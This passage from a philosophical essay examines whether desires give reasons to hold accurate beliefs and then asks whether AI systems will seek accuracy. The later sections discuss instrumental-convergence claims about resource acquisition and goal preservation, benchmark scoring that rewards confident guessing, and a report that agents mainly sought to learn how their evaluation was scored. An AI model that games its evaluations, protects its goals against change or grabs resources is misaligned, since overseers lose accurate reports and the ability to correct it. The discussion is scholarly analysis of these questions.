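Michelle Dyke argued in 2020 that the relevant goals belong to communities. A community with epistemic aims, such as understanding the world, adopts standards that guide its members towards those aims, and each member thereby has a reason to meet those standards. On this view, Kelly has a reason even if he does not care about Russell, because he belongs to such communities. The view also makes sense of how people criticise one another's beliefs.

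Dyke gives up Kornblith's idea that each person's reason comes from her own desires. Someone can therefore ask why she should care about her community's aims, much as Kornblith asked why anyone should care about Quine's. The standards might also vary between communities, whereas Kornblith wanted the same standard for everyone. For example, a sect that wanted unanimity more than truth could presumably give its members reasons to ignore evidence.

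Stephen Grimm takes another social approach, judging each belief by how well it promotes everybody's practical goals. To cover trivial beliefs, he holds that you are obliged to preserve anything you have that could be useful to other people. Berker objects that this would make it wrong to crumple up a random piece of paper, since someone might need a smooth one. Papineau raises a related difficulty for anyone who thinks we owe it to others to avoid error because we pass our beliefs on. This reason would not apply to a man marooned forever on a desert island, who will pass his beliefs to nobody.

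#### Embedded goals

In *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, Willoughby (2022) thinks instrumentalists went wrong by trying to show that everyone always has a reason to meet epistemic norms. He compares the norms with advice about health. Some people value health for its own sake, but it also helps those who don't to have a career, fall in love or dunk a basketball. He calls health an *embedded goal* because achieving it promotes so many other goals, and he thinks meeting epistemic norms is an embedded goal too.

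A person can have an embedded goal without knowing it. A child playing his first game of chess wants to win but has never heard of castling, the move that puts the king behind a rook for safety. Castling early is still an embedded goal for him, because it usually helps players win. Embedded goals are also steadier than the desires they serve. Someone may want to take a walk at six o'clock and watch television at seven, but good health will help her with most of what she wants at either time. Willoughby uses this steadiness to explain why reasons for belief seem not to depend on mood or circumstance, although they come from desires that do.

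Willoughby lists several ways in which following the evidence is useful, besides improving present decisions. A fact that bores you today might win you a million dollars on a quiz show. People who follow the evidence on small matters keep in practice for large ones. They also avoid alarming their friends by, for example, denying that there is a cup in front of them. Following the evidence usually takes little effort, and often less than believing against it, which Willoughby illustrates by inviting his readers to try believing that they are not reading.

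This view keeps Kornblith's central idea, that ordinary desires give people a reason to meet epistemic norms, and bases it on many desires and many kinds of benefit. It gives up the claim that everyone has this reason. A norm based on the goals people usually have would leave out a monk who wants only to repeat one prayer.

The health comparison also doesn't answer McGrath's particular question. Health matters a great deal to nearly everyone, but one apple makes almost no difference to it, so the goal of being healthy gives only a weak reason to eat this apple. Evidence about this cat seems to give a much stronger reason for belief.

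#### What people say about indifference

Willoughby suggested testing experimentally how uniformly people share Kelly's judgement. Müller and Díaz (2025) did so in *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, with 189 Americans in one study and 301 in another. Kelly, Kornblith and Dyke had commented on the questionnaire beforehand. Each participant read one of three short stories. In one, a woman called Nancy has no desire to know Delaware's official drink, and a very reliable friend tells her that it is milk.

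The researchers first asked participants whether certain statements about the story were true, to check that they accepted it as philosophers intend it. More than half in each study (109 and 174) gave at least one unexpected answer. The most common was that the character prefers true beliefs to false ones on the matter, which 69 people said in the first study and 106 in the second. Müller and Díaz then analysed the people who accepted the story, including those who disagreed only about whether a true belief would serve the character's other goals. These people tended to share Kelly's judgement. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the character ought to believe what she has learned averaged 5.5 in the first study and 5.6 in the second.

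The participants also rated statements that represented the philosophers' explanations. The table gives the correlation between agreeing with each statement and agreeing that the character ought to believe.

| Idea that the statement represents | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| She should prefer to follow the available information (Cowie, Steglich-Petersen) | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Her community has aims or values that the norms serve (Dyke) | 0.37 | 0.14 |
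| Ignoring information can lead her to bad decisions later (Kornblith) | 0.05 | not reported |
| Ignoring information can lead her to other false beliefs (Schroeder) | 0.13 | not reported |
| She ought to follow the information whatever anyone prefers (intrinsicalists) | 0.38 | 0.27 |

When Müller and Díaz considered all the statements together, only the one about what Nancy should prefer still predicted the judgement. They take this to favour Cowie's kind of instrumentalism. But anyone who thinks that Nancy ought to believe what the evidence supports will probably also think that she ought to prefer doing so, whatever the explanation. Müller and Díaz recognise that intrinsicalists could accept the preference statement too, but reply that participants agreed less with the intrinsicalist one. That was true in the first study, where the intrinsicalist statement averaged 4.4 and the preference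 statement 5.0. In the second, the intrinsicalist statement averaged slightly higher, at 4.8 against 4.7.

The results are mixed for Kornblith. If many people do prefer truth to error even about trivial things, then cases like Kelly's are rarer than philosophers suppose, and desire can supply a reason more often. But the statement closest to Kornblith's explanation had almost no connection with people's judgements. That doesn't refute him, since people can have a reason without knowing where it comes from. However, he can't claim that his account describes what people have in mind when they say that Nancy ought to believe her friend.

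### Whether desires give reasons at all

Kornblith, Leite and Willoughby all assume that a person's goals give her reasons. Kornblith treats this as the unmysterious part of his argument, but McGrath notes that many ethicists have questioned it in the last thirty years or so. Warren Quinn imagined a man with an urge to turn on radios wherever he goes. The urge alone does not seem to give him any reason to turn one on. According to T. M. Scanlon, reasons come from the things we desire, such as pleasure or achievement. If turning on radios gave the man pleasure, the pleasure would be his reason, and the urge would not give him another.

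If Quinn and Scanlon are right, Kornblith's argument has trouble with people who have unusual desires, whom he specifically wanted to include. If the desire to count blades of grass gives no reason to count them, then it gives no reason to have accurate beliefs about where the lawn ends. The dispute matters less for people with ordinary desires. Someone who wants a cup of tea usually has a reason to put the kettle on, whether that reason comes from her desire or from the pleasure of drinking the tea.

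Berker makes the same point about Kelly, who assumed that having the goal of asking a question gives you a reason to raise your hand. According to *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1*, philosophers now more commonly assume that this reason comes from having a *reason* to ask the question.

Kornblith might retreat to the idea that it is irrational to have a goal and neglect the means. Berker separates this requirement, *instrumental rationality*, from *instrumental reason*. You violate instrumental rationality if you intend an end, believe that some means is necessary for it, and don't intend to take the means. You violate instrumental reason if you have a conclusive reason to pursue an end, some means really is necessary for it, and you don't take it. Suppose a man intends to cure his cough and believes that only honey will do it. To be instrumentally rational, he must intend to take honey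 or give up either the goal or the belief. This holds whether or not honey cures coughs, so the requirement can't give him a reason to have accurate beliefs. It also applies to what he intends, whereas epistemic norms apply to what he believes.

McGrath suggests that Kornblith could repair the argument by claiming that every agent has a reason to have certain aims, whether or not she has them. She would then also have a reason to have beliefs that improve her chances of achieving those aims, and true beliefs do that. This would save the rest of the argument, and it would even cover Quinn's man, who presumably has a reason to want something better than having radios switched on. But the repair replaces an obvious premise, that everyone values something, with a disputed one, that everyone has a reason to value something. Naturalists would have to explain that reason without appealing to desire,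 and the appeal to desire was what made Kornblith's account attractive to them.

Côté-Bouchard thinks instrumentalists have neglected this problem. They often write as if showing that epistemic norms always serve our goals would establish their view, but it would do so only if goals can give rise to genuine reasons. Schroeder defends that claim at length, while philosophers such as Derek Parfit and David Enoch reject it.

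### Doing without norms of belief

Papineau avoids many of these difficulties by denying that there are any distinctive norms of belief. He agrees that people often ought to seek the truth, but only for moral, personal or perhaps aesthetic reasons. Doctors have a moral duty to find out how to cure diseases, but this doesn't require a special norm of belief, just as drivers' moral duty to drive carefully doesn't require a special "automotive" norm. Papineau wants accurate information about when Tottenham Hotspur are playing because he cares about football.

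Papineau therefore accepts what Kelly considers absurd, that there is nothing wrong with having a false belief about the kings of ancient Assyria if it will never affect any of your decisions and you keep it to yourself. He also thinks a false belief is sometimes better than a true one. He imagines John, whose family is prone to an untreatable cancer. John has the cancer but feels well, is confident that he doesn't have it, and never takes the simple test that would show he does. Papineau thinks John has done nothing wrong, since nothing could be done about the disease and his ignorance makes no practical difference to anyone.

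Papineau doesn't deny that such beliefs are unjustified, but he compares "unjustified" with the terms that chess players use to assess moves. A chess player who doesn't care about winning may have no reason to make the "best" move, just as the blackjack player who is trying to lose may have no reason to bet well. Papineau thinks that people who call a belief unjustified likewise assume that avoiding falsehood is valuable, and that where this assumption is false, their criticism gives the believer no reason to drop the belief. If Papineau is right, Kornblith would have to give up the principle that criticism of a belief always gives its holder a reason to drop it, though he could still claim that it usually does.

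Some of Papineau's opponents reply that norms are part of what makes a state a belief. On their view, a thought about Russell that wasn't subject to a norm of truth would be a hope or a fantasy. Papineau argues that in any sense in which this is true, no genuine instruction follows from it. A chess piece is a bishop partly because the rules require it to move diagonally, but a child who uses it as a toy soldier has no reason to move it that way.

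Papineau's main argument is that distinctive norms would be obscure. If John's error counts against him even when it harms nobody, we should be able to ask how much it counts compared with the distress he avoids. Papineau can't see how anyone would measure this. If nobody can, he doubts that the error has any bearing on what John should do.

Some philosophers would answer that epistemic and practical reasons can't be compared. They hold what Berker calls the *incommensurability thesis*, that there are facts about what a person ought to believe epistemically and facts about what he ought to believe practically, but no further fact about what he ought to believe all things considered. McGrath thinks that we have epistemic reasons, that they don't come from the benefits of following epistemic norms, and that we also have practical reasons to follow those norms. On that view, John's family history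 is a reason for him to doubt that he is healthy, just as the sight of the cat is a reason to think it is indoors.

Such a reason wouldn't require John to take the test, because it concerns what he should believe on the evidence he has, not whether he should look for more. But it would count against his confidence, since feeling well is weak evidence in a family like his. Even moderate doubt might spoil the months in which he still feels well, and Papineau sees no benefit to weigh against that loss.

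## Whether AI systems will in fact seek accurate beliefs

Omohundro and Bostrom can set aside the dispute about reasons because they predict what AI systems will do, and a system could look for information whether or not it has a reason to. But they still need to support the inference that systems will pursue accurate beliefs because such beliefs are useful. A system might not pursue accurate beliefs even if they would serve its goal, and it might have some that it never pursued.

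### Worth having and worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to this step in Bostrom's definition because something can be valuable to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow do many things, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he would rather have the time it would take. Similarly, a robot whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to improve its mind, since that would delay the milk.

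Some people reply that improving itself would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires, which Bostrom thinks we can't infer from its intelligence. Gallow's answer seems only partly right. An agent's desires affect how much it minds a delay but not how long a calculation takes, and a faster mind would delay the milk less.

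Gallow's imaginary superintelligence, Sia, is ideally rational, so it pursues whatever is worth pursuing. A real system may not recognise that information would help, because it has to judge this with the beliefs it already has. If those are overconfident, it will underrate the value of checking them. Suppose the toaster shopper has a credence of 0.99 that toaster B is sound, when the real chance is 0.5. By her own credences, buying B straight away is worth 9.9 and taking the infallible test first is worth 9.96, so she wouldn't pay even 0.1 for the test. Yet the test would raise her average result from 5 to 8. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognising what serves their goals, but better planning wouldn't correct this mistake if the planner started from the wrong credences.

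A system may also lack a stable goal. Suppose the chess robot could give up ten wins now to study, and would then win one extra game a day. If its goal has a 5% chance of changing each day, it can expect about 20 days of benefit, so studying is worthwhile. If the chance is 20%, it can expect only about five days, so studying isn't worthwhile. Omohundro predicts that systems will protect their goals, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require them to, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. General knowledge would probably help with whatever goal came next, but the robot would give that no weight if it judged everything by chess.

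Training can also shape behaviour without any reasoning by the system. Imagine two delivery robots that both check a map before setting out. One works out that a wrong turn wastes ten minutes and a check takes ten seconds. The other checks because its training reinforced whatever it did on successful trips, and it had usually checked the map on those trips. On an ordinary day they would behave the same way. If the map went out of date, the first robot might look for a better one, while the second would probably keep using the old one. Bostrom's prediction describes the first robot, since he expects agents to pursue what they recognise as useful. The second is accurate because accuracy was useful during its training. The theorems about world models concern only what can be inferred from an agent's choices, so they don't distinguish the two robots.

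### Which criticisms concern accuracy

*AI prediction case study 5*, by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, divides Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that AI systems of ordinary design could develop his drives, and a strong claim, that they very probably would. They consider the weak claim almost certainly true and test the strong one by looking for human counterexamples, assuming that an AI could have any motive a person has. Many people make little effort to reason better, and some avoid it on principle. The Puritan minister John Cotton warned that learning and wit make a person fitter to act for Satan. Others drink for pleasure, though it impairs their thinking. Omohundro must therefore assume either that advanced AI systems will have different motives from these people, or that such people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. Armstrong and his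 colleagues think this assumption may be true but find no real evidence for it in Omohundro's paper.

This criticism applies directly to accuracy, though some of the examples are weak. A reader who commented on the case study pointed out that people who spend money on trips to Tahiti still have a use for money, and that people who give up some rationality for pleasure may still value rationality as a means. Cotton thought that learning endangered what he cared about most, so he avoided it for the sake of his goals. Better counterexamples would be people who could improve their judgement with little effort and would gain by it but don't bother, and there seem to be plenty of them.

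The case study's other objections mostly concern the move to a utility function. Armstrong and his colleagues share Bostrom's doubt about how much exploitation matters, and add that an agent may worry that as a strict maximiser it would sacrifice values it had left out of its utility function. These are good reasons to doubt that every system will become the rational agent of economic theory, but they hardly affect the case for accuracy. An agent can learn more about its opponents, or correct its overconfidence, without adopting a utility function.

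In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018), the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström raises four difficulties for the framework: self-referential contradictions, a challenge from the physicist Max Tegmark, moral realism and the messiness of human motives. He calls his criticisms "far from conclusive". A 2019 interview with him on Philosophical Disquisitions, *Häggström on AI Motivations and Risk*, also covers incoherent goals and problems with distinguishing final from instrumental goals.

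None of these is chiefly about belief, but some have consequences for it. Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts. If a sufficiently accurate mind would discover those facts and come to care about them, a system that wanted only to count grains of sand might lose that goal by learning too much, so it would have a reason to avoid some truths. Tegmark questions whether goals stated in everyday terms still have a definite meaning once physics describes the world as an arrangement of particles. A simpler example is a system that wants to collect phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off. Once it learned that there is no phlogiston, it would have nothing to pursue. Omohundro predicts that systems will tend both to protect their goals and to seek information, and in cases like these the two tendencies could conflict. The messiness of human motives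 raises a more general problem, since an observer can't work out the best means for a system without settled ends.

### What the formal models cover

The mathematical support for instrumental convergence is stronger for resources than for information. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent that always takes the best available strategy in a universe made up of separate regions. It proves that if the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, but could use resources from it to do better elsewhere and can extract them without permanent loss, then every optimal strategy does something in that region to gain resources. The proof doesn't cover gathering evidence, because an agent that always finds the best strategy has nothing left to learn. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this is tantamount to assuming the agent is more or less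 omniscient. They suggest that a model of more limited agents might reveal incentives to gain computing power, to learn logical truths that are hard to compute, and to become more rational.

Gallow's model covers cognitive enhancement. He draws Sia's desires at random, so that no course of events is likelier to satisfy them than any other, and asks what Sia would then choose. Sia is equally likely to choose either of two options. With three or more, it is likelier to choose those whose results are more predictable. The expected value of an option with many possible outcomes is an average over them, so it is less often extreme and less often the highest. Gallow thinks that if Sia enhanced its mind, its later choices would be harder to foresee, so if anything the bias is against enhancement.

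The bias against enhancement can be small. Suppose Sia has two options that each lead to one certain outcome, and a third, enhancing its mind, that leads to one of four equally likely outcomes. If the values of all six outcomes come independently from the same bell curve, enhancement has the highest expected value 28% of the time and each of the others 36%.

Gallow doesn't apply the method to free information, where it gives a different answer. Suppose the world is in one of two equally likely states, and Sia can ask a question that reveals which one before choosing between two acts. If Sia doesn't care whether it has asked, Good's theorem applies and asking can't lower its expected utility. At the other extreme, how much Sia wants an outcome after asking might be unrelated to how much it wants the same outcome without asking. Even then, if all the values are drawn independently from one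 bell curve, asking has the higher expected utility about 58% of the time, because Sia can plan a different act for each answer. Most goals that a designer would choose are probably closer to the first case. The chess robot, for instance, doesn't care whether it has looked up its opponent's old games.

Gallow also describes a case in which Sia, which now wants only paperclips, gives some up to stay ignorant. Someone has analysed Sia's program and predicted whether it will later hand over one paperclip. If the prediction was yes, Sia has already received 100 paperclips. Sia follows *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the act that an agent would be gladdest to learn it had chosen. If Sia doesn't know the prediction, it will hand over the paperclip, because doing so is a sign that it has the 100. If it does know, handing one over would give it no new evidence, so it will refuse. The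 predictor will have foreseen this, so Sia will end up with nothing. Sia therefore gives up 90 paperclips at the start to avoid learning the prediction, and finishes with nine.

Sia is in a similar position to Ann, who gained by leaving her post unopened. Information harms both because someone else can foresee how they would respond to it. If Sia could commit in advance to handing over the paperclip, it could learn the prediction for free and finish with 99. A program that can rewrite its own code may be able to make such a commitment more easily than a person could, so the case seems a weak reason to expect advanced systems to avoid information in general.

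### What training rewards

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, give some evidence about how training affects accuracy. They often confidently make plausible but false statements, which researchers call *hallucinations*. Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, reports that in May 2025 he asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for his birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such errors to the two stages of training.

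In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model learns to assign probabilities to text from a huge collection of documents. The better its probabilities fit the documents, the lower its training penalty. If the model were systematically overconfident about the statements it rated likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the penalty, so training tends to remove this overconfidence. Pretraining thus pushes a model towards calibration, although the model does not seek it. But the probabilities fit the documents, which may be wrong about the world, so a model trained on text that repeats a myth will tend to repeat it too.

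A calibrated model can still make false statements. Suppose it knows nothing about a woman's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. Its credences are as good as its evidence allows, but if it names a date, it has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly, a calibrated model's error rate on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, will be at least the fraction of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. So if a fifth of the birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The idea behind the proof goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once to estimate how much remains unseen.

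Developers could avoid these errors by building a system that says "I don't know" whenever a question is outside its database. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the view that hallucinations are inevitable, and ask why they survive the second stage, *post-training*, in which developers adjust the model to give better answers. Post-training removes some errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. However, developers also want high scores on *benchmarks*, standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

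Under that marking scheme, a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. Suppose two models can each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and have a one in four chance of guessing each of the others right. The model that answers "I don't know" to the other 400 scores 600. The one that guesses scores about 700 but makes about 300 false statements. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of marking, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its instructions suggested that "I don't know" might score below a fair answer containing invented details.

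One proposal is to tell the model, in each question, how confident it should be before answering. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" earns 0. The average score from answering is then positive only if the chance of being right is above t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9.

| Chance that the answer is right | Average score with no penalty | Average score with a penalty of 1 | Average score with a penalty of 9 |
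|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −8.00 |
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues support their explanation with proofs and a survey of benchmarks, but not with an experiment that trains the same model under both marking schemes, so they show that there is a pressure towards guessing but not how much of the problem it causes. The wrong birthdays came from a 2025 model, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. But the argument about marking applies to any model that is ever unsure, however capable it is.

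### What a model asserts and what it represents

Right-or-wrong marking rewards confident assertion, but it doesn't reward false belief. To guess well, a model needs accurate information about which answer is most likely. But its score doesn't depend on how probable it considers that answer, so a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 scores as well as one that gives it 0.9, provided both rank it first. The toaster shopper was in a similar position, since her choice depended only on whether her credence was above 0.6. If benchmarks used many different confidence thresholds, a model would need accurate probabilities across the whole scale to get the best possible score, for the reason Levinstein gives about people who face many different decisions.

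There is some evidence that post-training harms calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts that OpenAI published in 2023, which compare the probability GPT-4 gave to its answers on multiple-choice questions with how often those answers were right. The two matched closely after pretraining and less closely after post-training. The charts cover one older model and one kind of question, so they are weak evidence about current systems.

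A model's statements can also differ from the information inside it. Saurav Kadavath and others reported in 2022 that researchers can partly predict whether a language model's answer is correct, either by questioning the model about the answer or by examining its *activations*, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. So a model that states a birthday with complete confidence may contain a signal that the date is probably wrong. But the model doesn't necessarily use that signal when it chooses its answer, even if researchers can extract it.

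This makes hallucinations poor evidence against Omohundro and Bostrom. Their prediction is about the beliefs a system uses to pursue its goal, and a system whose goal was a high score on these benchmarks would do best to estimate its chances of being right accurately and guess anyway. Hallucinations do not support the prediction either, because it is unclear whether a language model answering exam questions has a goal in the relevant sense. Training may simply have made confident answers more likely.

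### Systems that look for information

A system can gain accuracy by taking extra steps before it answers. In ten independent trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted 2 or 3 Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has only one. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the task is hard because language models receive words in chunks rather than letters. Spelling the word out recovers the letters. This resembles looking something up, but R1 may not in any sense work out that spelling the word will help. If training rewarded correct answers, and spelling words out produced more of them, R1 could have acquired the habit without any such reasoning.

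The same uncertainty affects evidence about *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks by taking actions on a computer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concludes that the agents in one incident seemed motivated mainly by understanding how their evaluation was scored. That information is useful to a system that aims for a high score, so the finding fits Bostrom's prediction. But facts about a test are a narrow kind of knowledge, and seeking them is very different from wanting an accurate picture of the world. Training on scored tasks might also have produced the tendency directly.

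A controlled experiment could help separate these explanations. An experimenter could have an agent choose repeatedly between two products like the toasters, and sell it tests of varying price and reliability. An agent that worked out the value of information would pay no more for a test than it was worth to the agent, and would change that limit when the products' values changed. An agent with a trained habit of checking might keep buying tests even when no result could change its choice. Many agents would probably do some of both, as people do, weighing the price sensibly in familiar tasks and relying on habit in unfamiliar ones.
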